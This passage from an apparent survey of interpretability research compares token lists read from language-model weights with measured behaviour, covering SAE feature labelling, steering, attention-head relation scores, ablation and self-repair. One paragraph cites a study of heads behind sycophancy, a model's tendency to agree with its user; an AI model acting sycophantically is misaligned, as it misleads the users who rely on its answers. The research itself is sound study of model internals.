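| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 87.2 |

Here MaxAct scores higher than VocabProj in every group, by about 30 points or more for MLP features. So a token list is a poor way to find out when an MLP feature fires.

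Neurons score high partly because of the scoring rule. A neuron almost always has some activation, so a useless label would pass about half the time. An SAE feature is zero on most text, and if it is zero on all ten sentences, the tie counts as a failure. The neurons' 71.2% therefore can't be compared directly with the 50.1% for Gemma's residual features.

Adding output evidence to the activating inputs raised the input score in all seven groups, by up to 14 points. This may be because knowing a feature's effect helps the labeller identify what its inputs have in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest, more simply, that a longer label contains more specific words, so the sentences written from it are more likely to include a word that activates the feature.

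### Layers, noise and human checks

VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved with depth, as expected of a method that leaves out the effects of later layers.

MLP features scored lower than residual features in all three models. For VocabProj the gap was 19 points in Gemma, 16 in Llama and 4.5 in GPT-2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, which might make their features harder to steer with. They matched the strength of the interventions, so smaller writes alone can't explain the gap. MaxAct shows a similar gap, so the cause seems to be the effects of MLP features rather than their token lists.

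Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2 to 3 points either way, but they cover the choice of features and not the choice of prompts. Labels from token lists were also sensitive to the wording of the labeller's prompt. Doubling the KL targets, to 0.5 and 1, gave similar scores on 800 features, but the text degenerated more. One feature about purchasing made the model repeat "purchase" over and over.

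Two human evaluations partly support the results. On 100 features, the judge's choices matched those of three graduate students closely enough to pass a statistical test for whether it could replace human annotators. Six graduate students also rated how well labels for another 100 features described the features' inputs and effects. They rated MaxAct higher for inputs and VocabProj higher for effects, but VocabProj's lead was smaller than expected. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect the lead was small because people struggle to spot subtle changes spread over many texts.

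### When the two descriptions differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 Gemma features by hand. They looked only at labels that had passed both tests, so both descriptions of each feature had some support.

| Relation between the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each describes a different part of what the feature does, and together they make sense | 23% |
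| The token list suggests a broader concept than the inputs | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, explains one of the complementary pairs. The feature fires on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and its token list contains "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". It seems to help complete phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day", so amplifying it would probably produce text about dates rather than elections.

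At least one of the unrelated pairs may be a labelling error. The MaxAct label was "notable locations, organizations, or events", while the VocabProj label was a long description of self-reflection, purpose and generalisation. The TokenChange label for the same feature includes the word "general". If the token list was mostly forms of that word, the VocabProj label wrongly attributes a philosophical theme to a feature that promotes a single word. TokenChange and VocabProj labels were often similar, so the researchers left TokenChange out of the comparison. This similarity is modest evidence that the projected and measured lists often share a theme.

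### Features that seemed dead

A feature is "dead" if no text in a researcher's dataset activates it, so MaxAct has no examples to use. In some of the Gemma autoencoders, up to 29% of features were dead. The share depends on the dataset. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a large autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B never fired on one dataset, but only 1% never fired on another that was closer to the autoencoder's training data.

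Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2-2B and tried to activate them using their token lists. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the VocabProj and TokenChange labels, and a program built 1,450 strings by combining tokens from the lists at random. Of the residual features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1% of the MLP features. One feature that activated had the VocabProj label "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". A line about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and amplifying it made the model write about games.

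Most of the revivals came from less natural prompts. In 73% of them, a successful prompt was just the marker that opens a text followed by a single listed token, while Gemini's sentences worked in only 12%. The study also didn't try prompts from other features' lists as a control. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some features might have fired on almost any unusual string. The experiment shows that many dead features can fire, but not how often the token list correctly predicted what would make them fire.

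### Testing the tokens themselves

Labeling a feature adds a step that can go wrong. Arad and colleagues avoided this by working directly with the top 20 tokens in each feature's list. They sampled 100 residual features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and gave each feature two scores.

The **input score** is the share of texts in which the feature activates most strongly on a token from its token list. If this happens in 41 of 50 texts, the input score is 0.82.

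The **output score** measures whether amplification raises a listed token. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature by ten times the strongest feature activation at that point. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest and calculate

output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) · probability.

In practice, the rank hardly affects the score, which is close to the highest probability that the model gives any listed token after amplification. Gemma-2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th scores 99.6% of its probability.

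The "hair" feature from the previous section has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, while the "primary" feature has an output score of 0.000005 and an input score of 0.82. Both lists would get high coherence scores, which would not show that only the "hair" feature is useful for steering.

The difference mostly follows depth. Features in the first half of the network tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reverses in the last third, and features in between tend to score low on both. A token list for an early-layer feature therefore often contains the word the feature detects, even though researchers usually read the list as a description of the output. A likely reason is that Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. A feature that detects "primary" can point in nearly the same direction as that word's embedding, so the projection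 returns the same word.

Arad and colleagues report that few features score high on both measures. They give no percentage, but their plot shows most features close to one axis or the other. One feature that does score high on both has "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it makes the model write "lenses", which is further down the list. Others have "long" at the top and produce "term", or have "missions" at the top and produce "statement". These features seem to respond to a word and promote what usually follows it. Arad and colleagues checked this using counts of how often words appear together, for 100 to 200 word pairs per model. Features with input scores of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that go with their top token, whatever their output scores.

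A high output score is less informative than a score near zero, because very strong amplification automatically pushes the output towards the token list. A score near zero means that even a very large push gave none of the 20 listed tokens much probability.

### Choosing features by output score

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score predicts successful steering. They had the model generate up to 20 tokens after each of 50 openings and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared. For each feature, they used the steering strength that best balanced this count against the text's fluency.

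Without selection, texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens. Dropping every feature with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of them, raised the average by about 0.4. Keeping only features with scores of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain comes from favouring later layers, where the average was already about 0.8 before selection.

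This experiment is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success count the same 20 tokens. It shows that a quick test on one prompt predicts what happens over 20 tokens of text, but it can't show that the list describes the feature well by any outside standard.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It pairs each concept with an SAE feature. A language model then scores the steered text on whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The table shows the harmonic mean of the three scores for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

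| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' run, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised steering method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selecting features improved the result by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own run without selection. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their selected features with the scores AxBench reported. Their run without selection scored much higher than AxBench's, possibly because it used different instructions.

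The comparison with ReFT-r1 also favours the selected features, because removing a feature removes its concept from their average, while the other methods' averages still include the difficult concepts. The higher average doesn't help a user who needs one of the removed concepts. But users can use selection to identify features that are likely to fail before relying on them, which they couldn't do with activation-based descriptions.

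### Steering with a single token

Bhalla and colleagues tested the unembedding itself as a steering tool. They used the logit lens to turn the residual stream into token scores, raised the score of a chosen token such as "coffee", and converted the scores back into a vector. The unembedding has no exact inverse, so they used a pseudoinverse, which finds the vector whose token scores are closest to the edited ones.

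In the toy model, no two-dimensional vector can raise "dog" by 4 points and leave the other four tokens unchanged. The closest one is about (1.16, −0.90), which raises "dog" by 2.3 and "puppy" by 1.3 and lowers "tax" by 1.2. Editing one token's score therefore also changes the scores of tokens with similar rows.

Bhalla and colleagues compared this method with the tuned lens (which adds a learned correction to the logit lens), SAE features, and linear probes (classifiers trained to detect a concept). They tested GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B using 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", and ten topics, including chess, coffee, snow and San Francisco. The **intervention success rate** is how often the edited model's text mentions the topic.

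When the methods changed the model's internal vector by the same amount, the logit lens generally had the highest success rate. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the weaker results for SAE features largely to errors in their labels, and those for probes to accidental correlations in the training examples. Every method's success rate varied across topics and models.

The topics suit the logit lens, which has a direction for every token. A topic such as "politeness" has no single token, so the advantage may not extend to it. The result also concerns directions built from the unembedding, not the token lists of components the model learned. It does suggest that adding a token's direction in the middle of a network often makes the model produce that token. When a feature with a clear token list fails to steer the model, the more likely causes are a bad label or a later layer that uses the feature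 for something else, as with "primary" and "school".

Stronger interventions were more successful but often made the text less coherent. Bhalla and colleagues measured coherence by having Llama-3.1-8B rate each output's grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better balance of success and coherence than any of the internal methods, and AxBench's scores also favour prompting. Token lists may still help researchers understand features, but neither study gives a reason to prefer them to a prompt for steering towards a simple topic.

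### Later work

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the view that activations are a poor basis for choosing features. Many steering methods rank features by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour, then amplify the top-ranked ones. Across several methods and tasks, these were not the best features available. Features whose directions closely resembled a probe's direction for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, even when they weren't ranked at the top. One reason may be that autoencoders often split a concept across several similar features. A token list that seems to describe a feature well may then describe only part of the concept, and amplifying that feature alone would have a limited effect.

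There is still no agreed way to judge whether a label is right, and *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) starts from this lack of standard evaluation methods. The studies above each define success differently, as a judge's choice among three sets of texts, the probability of one listed token, or a mention of a topic. A feature could easily pass one of these tests and fail another, so their percentages can't be pooled into a single rate of agreement.

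Automatic labelling may already be moving towards combining activations with token lists. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, shows two automatic labels for one feature in Gemma-2-9B. The older type of label, based on tokens and activations, is "instances of the word 'ultimate.'" The other is "ultimate followed by a noun", and its labelling method has both activations and logits in its name, which suggests that the labeller also saw a token list. The second label adds a claim about what comes next, which an amplification test could check.

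## Do token mappings read from an attention head's weights match its behaviour?

The features in the previous section each write in a fixed direction, so one token list can describe each of them. The direction an attention head writes in depends on the tokens it attends to. A head that turns countries into capitals should promote "Paris" when it attends to "France" and "Cairo" when it attends to "Egypt". Researchers therefore describe a head with a table in which each row is the token list for one token the head might attend to.

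### A list for every source token

A head has two sets of weights. The query and key weights determine how much attention each position in the text gets, and the value and output weights determine what the head writes when it attends there. Multiplying the value and output weights together gives one matrix, W_VO, which turns the vector a head reads into the vector it writes. The token table is then

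M = E · W_VO · U,

where E is the embedding, with one row per token, and U is the unembedding, arranged with one column per token. The entry in row s and column t shows how much the head raises the logit of the target token t when all its attention is on the source token s, ignoring normalisation. For GPT-2, each head's table has about 2.5 billion entries. A small corner of one might look like this:

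| Source | Paris | Cairo | Santiago | city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Egypt | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Chile | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If the head puts 60% of its attention on "France" and 40% on "Egypt", it adds their two rows in the same proportions, giving 3.4 for "Paris", 3 for "city" and 2.2 for "Cairo". A single list made by averaging the three rows would put "city" at the top and hide the link between each country and its capital.

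Researchers first used such tables to look for particular kinds of head. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a 2021 proposal by Elhage and colleagues to detect copying heads by counting the table's positive real eigenvalues. Each such eigenvalue corresponds to a mixture of tokens that raises its own logits when the head attends to it.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the token table read from one head's weights largely matches what the head writes on real text. The head, in GPT-2 small, lowers the logits of words it attends to. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict a second "love", and the head attends back to the first one and suppresses the repeat. For 84.7% of source tokens, the table lists the token itself among the ten the head suppresses most. On web text, when the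 head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.2% of cases. Keeping only the part of the head's output that suppresses the attended token preserved 81.1% of the head's direct effect on the predictions.

### Scoring heads on known relations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this approach to every head in a model. Their method, MAPS, starts from a list of word pairs that share a relation, such as France and Paris. A head's relation score is

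relation score = (pairs whose target is in the top k of the source's row) / (all pairs).

In the toy table, the country-to-capital score is 2/3 with k = 1, because "city" ranks above "Santiago" in Chile's row. With k = 2, the score is 1. MAPS uses the bottom k instead to find heads that suppress a target.

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations:

| Category | Relations |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic | copying a word, copying a name, first letter, last letter, following year |
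| Knowledge | country to capital, country to language, object to broader class, product to company, occupation to workplace |
| Linguistic | comparative, superlative, pronoun, past tense, antonym, synonym, homophone, compound word |
| Translation | English to French, English to Spanish |

The six models were GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. For most relations, k was 25 for the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more variants of each word, and 10 for the others. For the two copying relations, k was 1 or 3. For every model except Llama-3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva also passed each embedding through the first MLP before computing the table, since that layer seems to complete the token's embedding.

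MAPS counts a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. To check this threshold, MAPS was also run on random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread as the real heads in each layer. Five of GPT-2 xl's 1,200 random matrices passed for some relation, compared with 250 of its real heads. None of the random matrices for the other five models passed. Similarities between embeddings alone therefore don't explain the real heads' scores.

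The threshold is still low enough to admit heads that ignore the pairing. A Llama head that promoted the same 25 capitals whatever country it attended to would score 25/45, or 56%, on the test's 45 countries, without matching any country to its own capital. The best real head in Llama-3.1 8B scored 49%. For Pythia, with k = 10 and 32 countries, such a head would score 31%, but the best real heads scored 97%, which requires much more specific rows. Shuffling the pairs, so that France goes with Cairo, would expose this problem, but random matrices can't, because they don't favour capitals.

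Most of the heads that passed were in the middle and upper layers. GPT-2 xl had 60 country-to-capital heads, while Llama-3.1 8B had five. Only the largest model had any heads for homophones, and it had two.

### Comparing the table with a head's output

Elhelo and Geva validated the scores in two ways. First, they ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England", projected each head's output at the last token onto the vocabulary, and checked whether "London" was among the top k tokens. This gave each head a score based on its output, which they correlated with the score from its weights. They did this once with normal attention and once with each head forced to attend only to the source word. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1 8B.

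| Relation | Correlation, source word only | Correlation, normal attention | Best relation score of any head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| First letter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Occupation to workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

These correlations compare one vocabulary projection with another. Both scores are computed by multiplying a head's output by the unembedding and checking whether the target ranks near the top, and neither uses the model's predictions. The correlation would be just as high if later layers made no use of the heads' outputs.

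The comparison is informative, though, because the table uses a word's vector from the start of the network, while a head in layer 20 reads a vector to which 19 layers have already added their output. A high correlation shows that the mapping still holds after those changes, but the correlation may depend on relatively few heads. In Llama-3.1 8B, only 70 of the 1,024 heads have a name-copying score above zero. For occupation to workplace, no head scores more than 10%, so there is little to correlate.

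Normal attention can lower these correlations, as it did for last letters, from 0.67 to 0.36. Some fell further in other models, such as the one for word copying in Pythia 6.9B, which went from 0.88 to 0.45. Elhelo and Geva suggest that heads may switch operations depending on the context. The weights of one head in GPT-2 small correctly showed that it could copy names, with a score of 0.88, but whether it did so depended on the prompt. It promoted the name in only 23% of cases on "This is a document about" prompts, but in 92% when the prompt contained examples of names being copied.

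The tables cover only single tokens, but a word's last token often carries information about the whole word. Elhelo and Geva therefore repeated the comparison with multi-token source words, for 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting. In 53 of them, the correlation was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower, and in the other 11 it was at most 0.13 lower.

### Removing the heads

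The second validation tests how removing heads affects the model's answers. Elhelo and Geva wrote prompts that require a relation, such as "The capital of France is", and ranked the heads by their relation score. They then removed the top heads by setting their outputs to zero at the prompt's last token. They removed only heads with scores above zero, up to 150 of them (250 in Llama-3.1 70B), and stopped early if accuracy reached zero. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads and also tested the model on control tasks that use other relations. The table gives accuracies for Pythia 12B.

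| Relation | Heads removed | Intact model | Top heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Country to language | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Name copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
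| First letter | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Object to broader class | 75 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.90, 0.87 |
| Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

The country-to-capital result is strong evidence that the scores pick out heads the model needs for this task. Without the top-scoring heads, the model could no longer name a single capital, but it did as well as before on the control tasks. The damage was less specific for comparatives. Copying was the most robust. Pythia still copied 68% of the words correctly without the 150 top-scoring heads, about a tenth of its total, so it must have other ways to repeat a word.

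The effects were often smaller in the Llama models. In the 70B model, removing the 154 top heads for pronouns left accuracy at 0.98. Removing 250 heads for copying lowered accuracy from 0.97 to 0.68, but accuracy on the control tasks fell almost as much, from 0.97 to 0.75. The 8B model was more sensitive. Removing only 19 of its heads cut accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22, and for 9 of 11 relations the drop was larger than in both comparisons.

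Both comparisons may make the results look somewhat more specific than they are. Elhelo and Geva chose control tasks that shared less than 15% of the target relation's heads, so performance on a more closely related task might have dropped more. They also drew the random heads from the whole model, although the top-scoring heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers and may write larger vectors. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) uses a stricter control when it removes heads. In place of each selected head, the control removes one chosen at random from the four heads in the same layer whose outputs are closest in size. The paper also selects the heads on one part of the data and tests them on another.

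### What a group removal shows about one head

Removing 75 heads together can't show what each of them does. Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B passed the 15% threshold for the country-to-capital relation, so more than half of the removed heads don't implement it even by MAPS's own definition. Accuracy also doesn't show how much each head contributes. Suppose "Paris" leads its nearest rival by 3 logits. If each of the 75 heads contributes 0.05 to that lead, removing them all leaves "Paris" 0.75 behind. The result is the same if one head contributes 3.75 and the others contribute nothing.

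Removing heads one at a time doesn't fully solve this, because a head's effect depends on which others are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained one gate per head to scale its output anywhere from zero to its full value while a Llama model performed a task. They repeated the training from ten random starts for each task. Across all tasks, 84% of heads clearly helped or hindered the model in at least one run, but on syntax problems fewer than 2% helped in all ten. The models seem to contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task. A head with an accurate table may therefore look useless when another set can perform the task without it.

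The effects of removing different heads can also overlap. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), reports that removing six important heads together had an effect only 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of their separate effects. Each removal may disrupt much of the same computation. The paper instead attributes the shortfall to the heads compensating for one another, which seems less likely because removed heads can't compensate. Either way, dividing a group's effect by its size doesn't give the effect of one head.

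Two smaller studies identified heads from their weights and then removed them one at a time. Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, looked for successor heads, which map "2" to "3" and "Monday" to "Tuesday", in an 18-layer model. The best head's table ranked the correct successor first for about 80% of the tokens. The researchers then replaced each head's output with its average and measured how much the correct token's logit fell. The three heads with the best table scores caused the first, third and fifth largest drops. The heads that caused the second and fourth largest drops had low table scores and were in earlier layers, where they may have supplied information to later layers.

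The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes a similar test with 54 pairs such as "hot" and "cold". In two of the four models with the clearest antonym heads, the top-scoring head was also the most important one for the task. So a high-scoring head probably matters, but the score doesn't reliably identify the head that matters most.

### Labelling heads automatically

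A relation score can find only relations that a researcher thought to test. MAPS therefore has a second mode, which picks out a head's most prominent mappings and asks GPT-4o to describe them. Picking the largest entries in the table would favour tokens with long embedding vectors, because doubling a token's embedding doubles its whole row. Elhelo and Geva instead rank source tokens by

saliency = (length of the vector after multiplying by W_VO) / (length before),

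which doesn't change when the embedding doubles. They take the 30 most salient tokens and list the top five targets for each. In GPT-2 xl, these mappings had almost no overlap with the largest entries in the table.

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. One Pythia head maps a period of time to a longer one, such as "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". A head in GPT-2 xl maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship".

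Five graduate students checked GPT-4o's answers for 272 randomly chosen heads. They counted a pattern only if it held for at least 20 of the 30 source tokens. GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern for 80% of the heads. In 87% of its errors, or about 17% of all the heads in the sample, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the same rate applies to every head, only about 45% of heads, rather than 62%, have a label for a pattern that people can see. GPT-4o found nearly all the patterns the students could see, and they called fewer than 2% of its descriptions poor. They read each description alongside the mappings, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

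The study tests whether a label fits the table. Elhelo and Geva didn't remove the heads to see, for example, whether losing the time-period head made the model worse at going from months to years. The labels therefore have weaker support than the 20 predefined relations.

### What the table leaves out

The table's biggest omission is attention. It shows what a head would write if it attended to "France", but the query and key weights determine whether it attends to that token. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes attention patterns as short computer programs. Researchers can replace a head's real attention with such a program and measure how the model performs, which they can't do with a verbal label.

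*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads using both where they attend and what they write. It projects what each head writes from each position during a run, and compares this combined score with one that uses the attention weights alone. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads by the combined score reduced performance to zero, compared with 0.148 for the attention-only score. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the top 20 heads did more damage with the attention-only score, which reduced performance to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the combined score. Across six models, including the projection made the selected heads more likely to matter, though it didn't always find the most damaging set.

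Even when a head attends as expected, it may do more than its best-known mapping suggests. *Successor Heads* (2023) found that one such head in Pythia-1.4B showed four distinct kinds of behaviour on random passages of ordinary text, including counting up. MAPS also can't express operations that aren't pairs of tokens, such as completing idioms or tracking positions, and it finds little in early layers, whose output the unembedding may not yet be able to decode.

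Finally, M leaves out the head's bias terms, which add the same vector whichever token the head attends to. In the toy table, a bias might add 2 to "city" in every row, which would push "Paris" into a tie for first place and "Cairo" into second. *Beyond Components* includes the biases by adding a constant entry to the head's input. It then splits each head into singular directions, as Millidge and Black did, and learns how far it can turn down each direction without changing the model's output on a task. In the heads that copy names, only a few directions contributed much. The full table for such a head sums all its directions, so its most prominent mappings may come from a direction the model doesn't use for the task.

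## How often does a readout agree with the effect of removing a component?

The projection measures a component's direct effect, while ablation measures its total effect. Studies that compare the two don't support a single rate of agreement. The effects are usually close in the last few layers and often far apart in earlier ones. When they differ, how useful the token list still is depends on the cause of the difference.

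### Whole layers

McGrath and colleagues made the comparison for every layer of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and gave each layer two importance scores for the token that the model ranked first:

- The unembedding score is the logit that the layer's own output gives the token, with the normalisation frozen.
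- The ablation score is how far the token's logit falls when the layer's output comes from a different prompt.

For most prompts and layers, the ablation score was smaller than the unembedding score. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away what that layer wrote and may also break later layers that relied on it. The two scores correlated poorly in all but the late layers.

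The cause was self-repair. McGrath and colleagues compared the total change in the later layers' direct effects after each ablation with the direct effect of the layer they had removed. The relationship was strongest for the attention layer at depth 23, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. The more that layer promoted the token, the more the later layers made up for its loss, so the 92% is closer to a measure of disagreement between readout and ablation than of agreement. The repair was only partial, with a slope below one at every layer after 13.

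An ablation with no effect is also ambiguous, as two simplified circuits in the same paper show. In the first, a component adds 4 to the logit of "dog", and a backup adds 4 only if that component is missing. In the second, the component adds 4 and a later component always subtracts whatever was added. Removing the component doesn't change the final logit in either circuit. But in the intact model, the component was the reason "dog" went up in the first circuit, while it made no difference in the second. The ablation alone therefore can't show whether a token list that names "dog" is useful, as in the first circuit, or misleading, as in the second.

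### Single heads

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads, rather than whole layers, from models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They ran the models on text from their training distribution and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. For many heads in later layers, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect because the rest of the model partly compensated for the removal.

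Individual tokens vary widely around these averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted results for four heads from Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. For two of the heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head, even though one of the two often had a large direct effect. On some tokens, the rest of the model more than made up for the loss, so removing a head that promoted the correct token raised that token's logit.

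Rushing and Nanda think ablation is still good enough for finding the components that matter for a task, because importance varies so much between components that even a large error rarely changes which ones stand out. That is reasonable for sorting components, but less helpful for checking a token list, where the size of the predicted effect is part of the claim.

Some of the repair happens without any later component. A head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing the head shrinks the stream and the final divisor, which enlarges the remaining contributions to the logits. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller. The logit loses about 0.5 from the missing head and gains about 0.3 from the smaller divisor, so it falls by only about 0.2.

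Replacing the output of one Pythia-160M head shrank the normalisation divisor 91% of the time when the replacement came from other text, 99% of the time when it was the head's average output, and every time when it was zero. These figures cover the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values before averaging.

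Another part of the repair comes from neurons that were lowering the token's logit and lower it less once the head is removed. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary with the text. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher can't correct a head's readout by subtracting a fixed set of neurons.

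### Repair or a standing counterweight?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that it has one. On their account, the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already counteracting the removed component before the ablation.

Their experiment also tests token lists directly. They asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether short factual statements were true or false. They chose neurons and other directions purely by their token lists, keeping any that promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsity in any language. To see what each one did, they replaced its activation with the value it had on a matching statement with the opposite truth value.

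In each model, swapping just one or two neurons removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. Of the other candidates, some had no effect and some favored the wrong answer. In Llama, the neuron that mattered promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". Another neuron suppresses "lie", "lies" and "lying", yet it slightly opposed the correct verdict. A reader who saw only the two token lists would have little reason to expect such different effects. The researchers had already noticed the important neurons from their activations, so the selection wasn't completely blind, but the scan of the token lists found them again.

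Ahmad and colleagues then changed the important neurons in steps, on a scale they call the dose. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. An activation of 6 is a dose of +1, the midpoint of 4 is a dose of 0, and 2 is a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2. In this example, a zero ablation therefore inserts a signal for "false" twice as strong as a real false statement would produce, rather than just removing the signal for "true".

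Of the 81 candidates that the important neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly along a straight line:

contribution to the verdict = baseline + slope · dose.

The slope was negative for 52 of the components, which the paper calls counterweights, and positive for 16, which it calls relays. For example, a counterweight with a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, where the dose is +1, and +1 when the dose falls to 0. An ablation study would record this 3-unit increase as compensation, although the component's baseline and slope have not changed.

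Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at doses in between with a typical error of 9% of the response range. The lines were steeper when the candidate's reading weights lined up with the important neuron's writing vector (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), so the slope can be partly predicted from the weights. These results are good evidence for a standing connection in this task, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the main experiment covers one kind of question and the response is linear only between doses of −1 and +1.

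The same account may explain the scatter that Rushing and Nanda saw. Setting a component to zero or to its average changes it by a different amount on every prompt, so the effects could look erratic even if a fixed rule links the size of the change to the response. Nobody has shown that this explains the scatter on ordinary text. The two studies also differ on normalisation, which explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. One likely reason is that swapping a neuron's value between two nearly identical statements hardly changes the size of the residual stream, while replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text often changes it noticeably.

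### Effects that the list can't show

Self-repair makes a component's total effect smaller than its readout. The entropy neurons described in the opening section show the opposite mismatch, with almost no readout but a substantial total effect.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons by searching the last layer for neurons with large output vectors that change all token scores by nearly the same amount. Training penalises large weights, so the size of these vectors suggested that they had a use the token scores didn't show. In GPT-2 small, the directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing span roughly a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

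By comparing ablations with the divisor free and frozen, Stolfo and colleagues calculated how much of each neuron's effect passes through the normalisation:

share through normalisation = 1 − (effect with divisor frozen) / (total effect).

If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 in the ordinary run and by 0.002 with the divisor frozen, 80% of the effect depends on the divisor changing. This share was highest for the neurons that wrote most along the nearly invisible directions. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

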